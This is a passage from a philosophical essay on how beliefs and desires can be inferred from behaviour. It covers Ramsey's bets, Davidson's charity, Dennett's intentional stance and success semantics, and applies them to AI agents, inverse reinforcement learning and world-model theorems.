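The arbitrary zero and unit do not affect the result. If he had doubled all the values and added 3, the three outcomes would be worth 3, 23 and 17, and the formula would give 14/20, which is still 0.7.

Ann has washing on the line, so rain is not ethically neutral for her. "Winning" must therefore mean the whole result of winning on a wet afternoon, and "losing" the whole result of losing on a dry one. The sure outcome must be worth 7 to her whatever the weather. Otherwise the formula's result would depend on how she feels about rain as well as how likely she thinks it is.

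Ramsey's method also depends on Ann's attitudes being fairly orderly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out that he presupposes her degrees of belief in a proposition and in its negation add up to 1. If she dislikes risk as such, she may settle for a sure outcome worth less than the gamble's expected value, and she will then seem less confident of rain than she is. Critics have also questioned the idea of an ethically neutral proposition, which Ramsey uses in his representation theorem. A representation theorem states conditions on someone's preferences under which we can represent her as having certain degrees of belief and desire. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls Ramsey's theorem "somewhat incomplete" and proposes a new one that doesn't need ethically neutral propositions.

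Whether the 0.7 describes anything in Ann's mind is a separate question. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey replaced his earlier psychological reading of such numbers and treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On the earlier reading, the gambles measure Ann's degree of belief as a thermometer measures temperature, and she would have that degree of belief even if nobody offered her a bet.

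On either reading, Ramsey measures how strongly Ann believes something but takes for granted what she believes. Her brother describes the gamble in words. If she thinks he said "snow", or doubts he will pay, the 0.7 is not her degree of belief in rain. To use the method on a stranger who speaks another language, her brother would first have to find out what the stranger thought he was offering.

### Davidson's interpreter

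Davidson takes up the problem here. Suppose Clara knows no Portuguese and wants to find out what her neighbour João believes. She can often tell that he holds a sentence true before she knows what it means, because he says it sincerely or nods when someone else says it. On Monday afternoon he holds "Está a chover" true, partly because of what it means in his language and partly because of what he believes about the weather. If Clara knew either, she could work out the other, but she knows neither.

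Davidson's solution is to assume that João is mostly right about his surroundings and mostly consistent, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Clara records when he accepts and rejects each sentence. She looks first for logical words. If adding a word regularly turns sentences he accepts into ones he rejects, and vice versa, the word probably means "not". She then turns to sentences that he accepts only at some times, and notices that he accepts "Está a chover" when it is raining nearby. She hypothesises that the sentence, when João says it, is true if and only if it is raining near him at the time. She leaves sentences about history or religion until last, because he accepts or rejects those whatever is happening around him. She interprets them using the words they share with sentences she already understands.

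Once Clara has interpreted enough of what João says, she can also find him mistaken. One dry evening he says "Está a chover" while somebody's garden hose is splashing his window. He runs to bring in the washing, and laughs at himself when he gets outside. So it is more sensible for Clara to keep her first hypothesis, that the sentence means "It is raining", and say that he had a false belief than to decide that it means "It is raining or someone is using a hose". Charity allows for many such mistakes, but it excludes an interpretation on which he is wrong about nearly everything, since Clara would then have no reason to think she had understood him.

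Richard Grandy objected in 1973 that an interpreter shouldn't always prefer to make people right. In his example, Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man with a martini glass and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man's glass contains water, and he isn't a philosopher. The only man with a martini is a philosopher, but he is in the garden, where Paul can't see him. On the principle of charity, it seems better to take Paul to have said something true about the man in the garden, but he has obviously made a mistake about the man in front of him. Grandy recommended attributing the beliefs that someone in Paul's position would naturally have. This is an improvement, and Davidson could accept most of it, since he also thought that an interpreter should make a speaker's errors intelligible.

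Davidson later combined this method with Ramsey's. His basic evidence was that someone would prefer one sentence to be true rather than another, which Clara might discover without knowing what either sentence means. From a large enough pattern of such preferences, she is supposed to work out João's meanings, degrees of belief and desires together. But holding a sentence true and preferring it to be true are already mental attitudes, so Davidson shows how to get from less specific facts about a mind to more specific ones. He did not claim to define belief in other terms.

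Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to know about what someone believes. On this view, João has no beliefs that such an interpreter would be bound to miss, though he can have beliefs without anyone actually interpreting him. Davidson also argued that only a creature that has communicated with others can have beliefs, and that a dog therefore has none. Hacker, however, thinks a dog can believe that its owner is at the door.

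Swampman, the replica of Davidson that lightning made from a tree, is an awkward case for Davidson's view of interpretation. Clara could interpret Swampman as easily as she could interpret Davidson, but Davidson said that Swampman has no thoughts. This is compatible with that view only if a fully informed interpreter would have to know how Swampman came into existence, as well as what she could learn by watching and listening to him.

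### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett's interpreter doesn't need her subject to speak. She first treats it as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has been able to perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. Then she predicts that it will do whatever would best get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. We could try to predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits (the physical stance) or from how its programmers designed it to work (the design stance). But it is usually far easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and to look for the best move.

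Dennett uses a telephone call to show how much the intentional stance can achieve. Mrs Gardner's husband rings to say that he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that within an hour or so a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. Dennett imagines a Martian who can predict the same events by calculating the movements of all the particles. The Martian would be amazed that a human could do it with so little information and almost no calculation. Dennett concludes that there is a real pattern in what people do, which the Martian would miss if he never thought of them as believing and wanting things.

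For Dennett, being a believer is just being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail. We could say that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, but we would predict nothing we couldn't predict from knowing that it is a thermostat. Stich objects that people often have irrational or bizarre beliefs, which nobody could work out by asking what they ought to believe. Dennett can reply that we look for a special explanation in such cases, perhaps the person's circumstances or a fault in the brain. But people who commit common fallacies are not malfunctioning in any obvious way, and we predict their mistakes quite well. We seem to do this by knowing how people usually think, not by assuming they are rational.

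Dennett's early writings gave many readers the impression that beliefs are only a useful fiction for interpreters. He later compared them to centres of gravity, which are abstract but can appear in true statements about a chair. On this view, the pattern in a person's behaviour is there whether or not anyone notices it. Having a belief is then rather like being visible. A stone on an empty beach is visible, even though we have to mention someone who sees to explain what "visible" means.

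The comparison also exposes a weakness in Dennett's view. A stone is visible because of its size and the way it reflects light, which we can describe without mentioning anyone's eyesight. Similarly, Ann's beliefs seem to explain why her friends can predict what she does, but Dennett says that having those beliefs consists in being predictable in that way. He could answer that the predictions succeed because of what goes on in her brain, but his opponents will then ask why those brain processes aren't the beliefs.

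Bringing in an interpreter adds to the circularity already noted in Dennett's account, because an interpreter who attributes beliefs to Ann must have beliefs of her own. If every believer needed an actual interpreter, that interpreter would need another, and so on. Interpretationists avoid this regress by requiring only a possible interpreter, but she too would have to be a believer.

### What would make an action succeed

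Ramsey also suggested how behaviour might determine what someone believes without an interpreter. In 1929 he described a belief as a "map by which we steer", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. In 1927 he imagined a chicken that avoids caterpillars of a certain kind because it once found them unpleasant. He thought we could call the chicken's behaviour a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, since avoiding them is useful if and only if they are.

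J. T. Whyte developed this idea in the early 1990s into a theory now known as success semantics. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, defends a version of it. Applied to Ann, the basic idea is this:

One of Ann's mental states is the belief that it is raining if, together with her desires, it tends to cause behaviour that would satisfy those desires if it were raining.

This theory helps with the disjunction problem. When the sound of the neighbour's hose puts Ann into the state in question, she takes an umbrella she doesn't need and brings in washing that would have dried outside. These actions would succeed if it were raining. The theory also explains what it is for her to be mistaken, which Hacker's opponents found difficult to explain. A belief is false when the condition for success doesn't hold.

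The theory resembles the definition that Chisholm criticised in the work of R. B. Braithwaite, Ramsey's friend and the editor of his papers, and it faces similar problems. Taking the umbrella keeps Ann dry only if it is raining and the umbrella doesn't leak, so the condition for success seems to be the content of her beliefs about rain and umbrellas taken together. This is why Whyte began with whole sets of beliefs. A false belief may also lead to success by luck. Shojaeenejad combines Whyte's use of whole sets with Bence Nanay's suggestion that a true belief need not guarantee success, as long as it makes success more probable whether or not the person's other beliefs are true.

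A more serious charge is that the theory is circular. It explains what Ann believes by what would satisfy her desires, so it needs an independent account of what she desires. If we said that she desires whatever her desire would lead her to bring about if her beliefs were true, we would be explaining beliefs by desires and desires by beliefs, as the behaviourists did.

Whyte tried to escape by starting with some basic desires whose content doesn't depend on any belief. Roughly, such a desire is for whatever would both remove it and reward the person, making her more likely to act similarly the next time she has it. The reward is necessary because of a problem Wittgenstein found in an earlier theory of Bertrand Russell's. If someone who wants an apple is punched in the stomach and loses his appetite, it would be absurd to say that he had wanted the punch all along. The punch removes the desire,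 but it doesn't encourage him to do the same again.

Shojaeenejad accepts this approach but objects to Whyte's example of a basic desire, the desire for chocolate. A convincing fake with the same taste, smell and crunch would be just as rewarding and would also make the desire go away, so by Whyte's test the desire would be for chocolate or fake chocolate. Shojaeenejad therefore starts from what he calls immediate desires, such as the desire for a chocolate-like taste. He argues that having the experience is enough to satisfy such a desire, whatever the person believes about it. He uses these desires to give content to a first set of beliefs, uses those beliefs to give content to further desires, and so on.

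His order of explanation avoids the original circle because each level relies only on levels he has already explained. It is less clear that it can account for every desire. On his account, a desire above the lowest level gets its content from the behaviour it causes. But Ann's wish that her grandmother had a happy childhood causes no behaviour that would bring that about, even if all her beliefs are true. The view works best for beliefs and desires that guide action, which are also the ones an observer would have the best chance of discovering from her behaviour.

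### What a competent agent's policy reveals

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind study how much we can learn from an idealised AI agent's behaviour if we already know its goals and know that it is good at achieving them. An agent's policy fully specifies how it would act after any sequence of inputs, which here include a goal. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a sufficiently competent agent determines, to a good approximation, how its environment responds to its actions.

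The assumed environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always observe the current one. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and these probabilities never change. Every state can be reached from every other. A simple goal is to reach one of certain states, at once or eventually, or to take a certain action there. A complex goal is a sequence of simple goals, or a choice among several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most 0.1 if, for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success is at least nine-tenths of the best possible chance.

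Imagine a robot in a building with a door that sticks. We want to know the probability *p* that the door opens when the robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Press the red button first, then push the door on 25 separate occasions, with the door opening at most *k* times.
- Press the green button first, then push the door on 25 separate occasions, with the door opening more than *k* times.

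The robot has to commit itself with its first action. If *k* is 2 and the door opens about half the time, it is very unlikely to open as few as twice, so a competent robot presses the green button. If *k* is 22, it presses the red one. We go through the values of *k* in order and divide the value at which the robot switches buttons by 25 to estimate *p*. We don't have to wait for the robot to push the door, because only its first action matters.

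Each push adds two steps to the goal, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the result. With the opening move, the 25 pushes make a goal of depth 51. If *n* is the greatest depth at which the robot is competent and *δ* is its failure rate, the error is at most:

|estimate − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

With a failure rate of 0.1, a true probability of 0.5 and a depth of 51, the bound is about 0.105. At depth 5001, which allows 2,500 pushes, it is about 0.0105, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many pushes. The bound is very cautious in this example, because with 25 pushes a robot that meets the condition has to switch at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

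Even an agent that often fails can reveal a great deal, because the error shrinks towards zero as the depth increases, provided the failure rate is below 1. Rare events are harder to detect. If the door opened only once in a thousand pushes, the bound at depth 51 would be about 0.0067, several times larger than the probability, so the robot could be as competent as the theorem requires and still behave as if the door never opened.

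Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the estimates fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, but the estimates were still good on average. The agents built an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The experiment shows that someone can recover such a model from an agent's choices alone, but it didn't test agents built without one.

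The result is different for agents that have only immediate goals, which they must achieve with their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent, even a perfect one, sets no limit on any of the probabilities. Suppose the robot wants a light to come on at once, and presses the left button instead of the right. If it is a perfect agent, the left button is at least as likely to work as the right. But its choice would be just as good if both buttons always worked or neither ever did.

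Ramsey can learn more than this from a single choice because he compares a gamble with a sure outcome and adjusts the sure outcome until Ann is indifferent between them. We similarly adjust the number *k* until the robot changes its choice. If an agent has only immediate goals, we have nothing comparable to adjust.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't always observe which state they are in. For agents that act partly at random, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because otherwise an agent could decide every either-or goal by coin toss and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For 25 pushes and the same figures as before, the bound on the error rises from about 0.105 to about 0.19.

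Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't act at random. We can ask a perfect robot to choose between the door opening once and the door sticking three times running. If it chooses the second, *p* is at most about 0.32. If it also prefers the door opening once to the door sticking four times running, *p* is at least about 0.28, so two choices narrow *p* to a small range.

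Surprisingly, his result for agents that can't see everything applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because there is no time limit. The robot only has to choose the likelier alternative at the start. After its first action, it can wander at random, and it will eventually push the door as often as the goal requires. Cifuentes points out that it may then achieve its goal without being able to tell that it has. He adds that the result can fail if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the environment's actual state. An agent to which everything looks the same can achieve goals of that kind without knowing anything about doors.

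Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model of the environment, but not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what it knows. They therefore stop short of saying that the robot believes the door opens half the time. Their theorem would apply equally to a machine that looked up each action in an enormous table, like the one in Block's example. They also contrast their result with a later theorem in Ramsey's tradition, by Leonard Savage, which fits beliefs and desires to any choices that are orderly enough, whether or not the beliefs are true. Because Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds in its environment, we can use their theorem to learn what the environment is really like.

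That assumption serves much the same purpose as Davidson's principle of charity, but it is stronger. Clara can find João mistaken about the rain, whereas a robot with badly mistaken expectations about the door would not be competent. Richens and colleagues describe a variation that allows for error. If we assume that the robot acts competently by the standards of its own model, the same questions will reveal that model, right or wrong. This is closer to discovering what the robot believes, but we have to assume from the start that it has something like beliefs.

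The theorem also assumes that the robot's goals are known. Richens and colleagues explain that planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model. Their own procedure derives the model from the policy and the goal. In each case we need two of the three to find the third, just as Ann's friends could work out what she believed about the weather if they already knew how much she minded getting wet.

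We also supply the names of the states from outside. We give the robot a string of symbols as its goal and decide that one of them stands for the open door. If we had used the same symbol for an open window, the robot would have responded identically, and we would have read its responses as a model of how the window behaves.

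## When the same behaviour fits different beliefs and desires

Suppose that Ann is indifferent between winning a picnic hamper if it rains this afternoon and winning the same hamper if it stays dry. She may think rain 50 per cent likely and value the hamper equally in both cases. Or she may think rain 80 per cent likely and value the hamper four times as much on a dry afternoon, when she could take it to the park. She would then think dry weather a quarter as likely as rain, but the hamper's greater value to her on a dry afternoon would exactly offset the lower chance of winning it.

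Her brother can't decide between these explanations by offering her more gambles, provided that dry weather makes every prize four times as valuable to her. Take a gamble that pays a prize *x* if it rains and a prize *y* if it doesn't, and let *u* give the value she puts on each prize on a wet afternoon. The gamble's expected value is:

- 0.5*u*(*x*) + 0.5*u*(*y*) if she thinks rain 50 per cent likely
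- 0.8*u*(*x*) + 0.2 × 4*u*(*y*), which is 0.8*u*(*x*) + 0.8*u*(*y*), if she thinks it 80 per cent likely

The second figure is always 1.6 times the first, so both explanations rank all such gambles in the same order.

Watching her respond to evidence doesn't show which beliefs and desires she has either. Suppose she hears a forecast that she thinks is four times as likely if rain is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, this multiplies her odds on rain by four. If she began at even odds and values the prize equally in either weather, her odds are now 4 to 1, and she values a bet on rain four times as much as the same bet on dry weather. If she began at 4 to 1 but values the prize four times as much in dry weather, her odds are now 16 to 1, and she still values the bet on rain four times as much as the other.

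Tsakas (2025) gives the general rule in *Belief identification by proxy*. If someone believes to degree *μ*(*s*) that the world is in state *s*, we can attribute a different degree of belief *μ′*(*s*) and multiply the value of every prize in that state by *μ*(*s*)/*μ′*(*s*). The product of probability and value stays the same, so the choices do too. For Ann, the factors are 0.5/0.8 for rain and 0.5/0.2 for dry weather, and the second is four times the first. By the same rule, her bets fit any degree of belief in rain strictly between 0 and 1.

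The two explanations differ in what they imply about Ann, unlike Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature. A dry afternoon should surprise her if she thinks rain 80 per cent likely, but not if she thinks it 50 per cent likely.

The trouble arises only if the weather changes how much the prizes are worth to Ann. A plain liking for sunshine doesn't affect her choices, because she gets the same weather whichever gamble she takes. Ramsey's method could detect a change in the prizes' worth if Ann compared having the hamper on a wet afternoon with having it on a dry one, and used his coin gambles to measure the difference. But her brother can't offer her a dry afternoon. She can tell him how she would rank the two, but then he is relying on what she says, not on what she chooses. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, claims that every complete solution has to use preferences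 that go beyond choices in this way.

### A bet on a husband's recovery

Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. The usual illustration, which Tsakas adapts, comes from letters between Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage. A neurological disease has left a man completely paralysed, and he may recover within a year. Extra money would mean more to his wife if he were well enough to enjoy it with her. If she refuses a bet on his recovery, we know she thinks it unlikely. If she accepts one, it may be because she expects him to recover or because she would value the money more if he did.

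In fact, we can learn little even from her refusal unless we know how much more the money would mean to her in one case than in the other. Savage's theorem gives her a unique degree of belief only because it assumes that money is worth the same to her in both cases. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious and said he would live with it "until something better comes along".

The same problem affects research on wishful thinking. Psychologists report that people overestimate the chances of political results they want. If an experimenter measures this with bets, a supporter who backs her own party may be too confident, or she may expect to enjoy her winnings more after a victory.

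Some economists have tried raising the stakes until the value of money outweighs everything else, but this requires either very large payments or hypothetical ones. Others, following Jacques Drèze, consider people who can influence the outcome themselves, but this approach doesn't work for the weather or for anything already settled.

Tsakas proposes adding a second uncertain event that the wife has no stake in once her husband's health is settled. Suppose he is in a drug trial, and she knows he had a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo, but not which he got. We offer her bets on which he got, and the bets count only if he recovers. Money is then worth the same to her whichever he took, so her choices show how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug, given that he recovers. We do the same for the case in which he stays paralysed.

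Say the answers are 3/4 and 1/3. If *r* is her degree of belief that he will recover, the two cases together must give the drug its 50 per cent:

(3/4)*r* + (1/3)(1 − *r*) = 1/2

So *r* is 2/5. A quarter of this, or 1/10, is the probability that he gets the placebo and recovers. Dividing by the 1/2 chance of getting the placebo gives 1/5, which is how likely she thinks he is to recover without the drug.

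The calculation fails if she thinks the drug makes no difference. Both answers would then be 1/2, and the equation would hold for every value of *r*. Tsakas also has to assume that she doesn't care which treatment her husband had, given how his health turns out, and this would be false if the drug had unpleasant side effects. In this example we also have to assume that she believes the 50 per cent figure. These assumptions are reasonable, and much better than assuming that she doesn't care whether he recovers. But they are about what she wants and believes, and they don't come from her bets.

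### Wanting to get wet and always failing

Ann has stayed dry all winter. Perhaps she wants to stay dry and is good at it, or she wants to get wet and is so bad at it that she always does exactly the wrong thing.

Computer scientists meet this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer a goal from behaviour so that a machine can help to achieve it. They describe the goal by a reward function *R*, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a "planner" *p*, which stands for all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The planner takes a reward function and produces a policy, so that *p*(*R*) is what the person does. For any planner *p* there is an opposite planner −*p*, which treats every reward as a penalty and every penalty as a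 reward:

(−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*)

If we give the opposite planner the opposite reward, the two changes cancel out:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

The woman who wants to stay dry and the woman who wants to get wet therefore behave identically in every situation. A robot that wrongly concluded that Ann wants to get wet would try to help her by hiding her umbrella.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that we already know everything Ann would do, so watching her for longer can't help. It would help a great deal if we could assume that she always acts in the best way for her goal. They report a 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who separated two kinds of ambiguity. The first is only that the zero and unit of reward are arbitrary, as they are in Ramsey's measurements. The second is that different goals may call for the same actions in one environment, and we can remove it by observing optimal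 behaviour in a wide enough range of environments. This result doesn't help if Ann's rationality is in question.

Any goal fits any behaviour, since we can always suppose a planner that ignores the goal and produces the behaviour anyway. Such explanations are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule them out by preferring the simplest explanation. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Every explanation of Ann's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce her policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd explanations are barely more complex than that. On one, Ann wants nothing and just behaves as she does. On another, her only desire at each moment is to do what she is doing.

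A sensible explanation has to include much more detail, such as how far Ann's biases distort each of her decisions. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people really wanted would have to separate out all such effects. So the sensible explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones. Its exact opposite is about equally complex, because reversing the planner and the reward takes only a few instructions.

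The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. They consider only "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but there is no agreed standard for what is reasonable. Their claim about the complexity of sensible explanations is also a conjecture. The argument about opposites is stronger, since it is hard to think of a natural language for describing goals in which "not" takes a long program to express.

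People nevertheless agree quite often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned all of these from observation. The most common assumption in practice is that people make mistakes at random, and make serious ones less often. This assumption fails when mistakes are regular. If Ann left her umbrella on the bus every Friday, we would have to conclude under this assumption that she wanted to get rid of it. Some researchers have therefore specified particular biases in advance, such as short-sightedness, and tried to infer them together with people's goals.

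### What a thermostat might believe

Armstrong and Mindermann hold the environment fixed and vary the goal and the planner. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo stay closer to Dennett's proposal by assuming that the system is rational and varying the beliefs and desires attributed to it.

A thermostat gets a reading of "cold" or "warm" every minute. It switches the heating on after "cold" and off after "warm". McGregor and colleagues ask in which imagined environments this policy would be optimal. Such an environment responds to the thermostat's actions by sending it readings, and has a signal for success that the thermostat never receives. The policy is optimal if no other policy has a better chance of producing success at least once. In that case, McGregor and colleagues count it as permissible to say that the thermostat believes it is in that environment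 and has success there as its goal.

For instance, suppose a thermostat turns the heating on after a cold reading and leaves it off after a warm one, and that this keeps the room comfortable for the next minute. Draughts and sunshine may make the next reading either cold or warm. An inspector will come once, at a time the thermostat can't predict, and the thermostat succeeds if he finds the room comfortable. Its rule is the best policy for this job, so we can interpret it, as we would expect, as having beliefs about the room's temperature. But suppose instead that the "cold" reading means the water in a tank is low, that the switch opens a tap, and that the inspector comes once to check the water level. The same rule is just as good for this job, so it is equally permissible to say that the thermostat has beliefs about water.

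Anything with inputs and outputs can be interpreted as believing that it is doomed. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a "doom" environment in which a system never succeeds, whatever it does. Every policy does equally badly there, so every policy is optimal, and any behaviour fits the belief that the system is in such an environment.

It seems more informative to require that the system's policy be the only optimal one. The environment then "specifies" the policy, because anyone who knew the environment and the goal could work out exactly what the system would do. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an environment exists for a system if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that it always responds in the same way to the same history of inputs.

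A policy that involves randomness can't be the only optimal one. If a faulty thermostat tosses a coin after every warm reading, we can treat its policy as a mixture of policies without coins. Its chance of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well. For a deterministic system, however, we can construct an environment in which its policy is the only optimal one. For example, a working thermostat might have an even chance of success every minute as long as it has always followed its rule, but no chance ever again after a single departure. Interpreting the thermostat this way means saying it believes that doing anything other than what it does would make success impossible.

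Several interpretations can still fit the same deterministic system, just as several riddles can have the same answer even if each has only one. The room, the water tank and the environment built to order all specify the thermostat's policy. As McGregor and colleagues point out, the result is bad news for anyone hoping to find a feature of behaviour that only agents have.

Their work also contains a case similar to Ann's bets. Suppose Ann texts her brother to ask him to bring in the washing, hears nothing back, and goes home to do it herself. She may be sure that he hasn't seen the message. Or she may think it 90 per cent likely that he has already brought the washing in, but go because her going will matter only if he hasn't. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an interpretation fits a system at one moment, a revised version of it will fit the next. The revision applies Bayes' theorem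 to what the system has sensed and done, and also assumes that the system has not yet succeeded. On this interpretation, Ann is sure that the washing is still out. They show that there is always another interpretation that we can revise without that assumption, and on that one Ann thinks her brother has probably brought the washing in.

McGregor and colleagues say that their framework can't yet rank these interpretations, though they don't claim that all of them are equally good. They also say that it leaves out Dennett's idea that treating something as a believer is much more useful for some systems than for others. It would be useful for Ann, whose behaviour is hard to predict in any other way, but it is hardly ever useful to explain a thermostat's behaviour by a fear of doom.

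### A machine that looks everything up

Ned Block's table machine, described in his 1981 article "Psychologism and Behaviorism", is a harder case for Dennett because the useful interpretation of it seems to be false. Programmers write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible, and the machine stores the list. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When they reply, it finds one that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on. Nobody could build it. Even with only a thousand things to type at each of thirty turns, it would need 10⁹⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But it is possible in principle, and it would talk about the weather as sensibly as Ann.

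If we consider only what the machine would type in reply to each message, any interpretation that fits a person who would give the same replies also fits the machine. The best way to predict what it will say is to treat it as believing things and wanting to answer. Yet most people who hear how it works agree with Block that it has no intelligence of its own.

Even if the programmers did all the thinking, that can't fully explain why the machine seems to be only looking things up. It would still seem that way if a lightning strike had produced it, with no programmers. And if engineers designed an artificial brain that worked like Ann's, few people would deny that it could think just because its designers had thought first.

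How the machine works inside seems to matter more. When Ann learns that it is raining, one change in her affects what she says about the washing, the cricket and her brother's walk home. Nothing in the machine corresponds to this change. Each entry belongs to one conversation, and if the programmers had made a mistake about rain, they would have to correct every conversation that mentioned rain. On Lewis's definition, therefore, the machine lacks the belief for the same reason as the umbrella stand with a single detector. It responds in the right way, but no state in it combines with various others to produce the response.

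### Ruling interpretations out

If behaviour fits too many interpretations, a philosopher can add a condition that the right one must meet, such as Davidson's principle of charity, on which an interpreter should take people to be mostly rational and mostly right. This excludes the interpretation on which Ann wants to get wet, because it would make her irrational in everything she did. It also suggests an answer about the hamper. If Ann has just read a forecast that gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, it is charitable to suppose that she believes it, and then her indifference shows that she values prizes more in dry weather.

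But charity about rationality favours one of the absurd explanations, that Ann's only desire is to do whatever she is doing, because on that explanation she never makes a mistake. To exclude it, the interpreter has to add that nobody sensible wants such a thing, which relies on a standard of what is worth wanting. Such standards may vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Charity therefore brings back two relations, one to the facts and evidence around Ann and one to an interpreter's standards. It also can't be used to study wishful thinking, because a psychologist who wants to know whether voters believe what the evidence supports can't begin by assuming that they do.

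In the 1980s Lewis proposed a further condition, that we should prefer interpretations whose contents involve natural properties. He thought that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that have them really resemble one another. Everything Ann has done so far fits both a belief about rain and a belief about "rain-or-later-snow", a made-up kind of weather that is rain until 2100 and snow afterwards. Rain is the more natural of the two, so Ann's belief is about rain. This condition brings back into the analysis a relation between her thoughts and objective similarities in the world, whether or not anyone has noticed them.

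Lewis's condition removes the bizarre interpretations but leaves most of the ordinary ones. Being wet is no less natural than being dry, an 80 per cent chance is no more natural than a 50 per cent one, and the temperature of a room is no more natural than the level of a tank. For the same reason, we can't answer the worry about programming languages by measuring simplicity in a language whose basic words stand for natural properties. Such a language would also still have a short word for "not". Lewis never meant the condition to work alone, and used it alongside a form of charity.

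Looking inside the system is a more direct approach, and Block's machine is the best argument for it. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give a precise version of this approach. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent must act without seeing the full state of its environment.) They assign each internal state of a machine a set of probabilities, which represent its beliefs about the environment, and require the assignment to be consistent with how the machine changes. Suppose that we interpret one state of a small weather device as the belief that rain is 50 per cent likely, and that we take the device to regard a damp reading as four times as likely in rain as in dry weather. For the interpretation to hold, a damp reading must move the device into a state that we interpret as the belief that rain is 80 per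 cent likely. The device's actions must also be the best ones, given the beliefs and goals we attribute to it.

The environment in question is only imagined, as it is for McGregor and colleagues, so the device's beliefs can be consistent but quite mistaken. The analysis therefore reintroduces each inner state's relations to the device's inputs, actions and other states, which exact duplicates would share, but no relation to the device's real surroundings.

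Biehl and Virgo's condition is still too weak to exclude Block's machine. The machine's place in its list always records the whole conversation so far. For any imagined environment in which its replies are the best ones, we can assign to each place the beliefs that Bayes' theorem would produce after that conversation, and the assignment will always be consistent. Excluding the machine requires a stronger condition on its interior, such as Lewis's requirement of separate states that work together.

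An interpretation may also be better than the behaviour suggests, once we know the agent's inner structure. In a puzzle that game theorists call the absent-minded driver, a man has to take the second exit from a motorway to get home, but the exits look the same and he can't remember whether he has passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best plan is to toss a coin at each exit, which gets him home a quarter of the time. This plan is uniquely best only because he can't remember. If he could, some plan that didn't rely on chance would do at least as well, whatever his goal. Someone who didn't know about his poor memory therefore couldn't explain the coin as the uniquely best way to achieve anything.

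McGregor and colleagues mention another distinction that their framework misses. A person may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the number of biscuits multiplied by itself is 49. Both beliefs are true in exactly the same circumstances, so the difference must lie in how the person represents the number. McGregor and colleagues suggest that we would need to consider how the person processes information, which could also explain the person's delays and errors.

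We can't tell from any of this whether the thermostat's state is about a room or a tank. It is natural to look next at where the device came from, as in causal and teleological theories of human thought. A manufacturer designed it to control heating, and its readings come from a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes. But this brings back relations to the past and the surroundings, which a duplicate might not share. If a plumber attached an identical control unit to a float in a water tank, its readings would be about the water level.

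History is less helpful in deciding what Ann wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't infer people's goals by explaining their apparent mistakes as good strategies for the conditions in which humans evolved. This would require human goals to be roughly those of evolution, which they certainly are not. A man who takes a vow of celibacy, for example, may be getting what he wants. Ann's own past is a better guide, since it includes the forecasts she has read and the picnics she has enjoyed. But her brother would again have to interpret what she did to learn how much she now values a dry afternoon.

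## Judging whether an AI system has beliefs or goals

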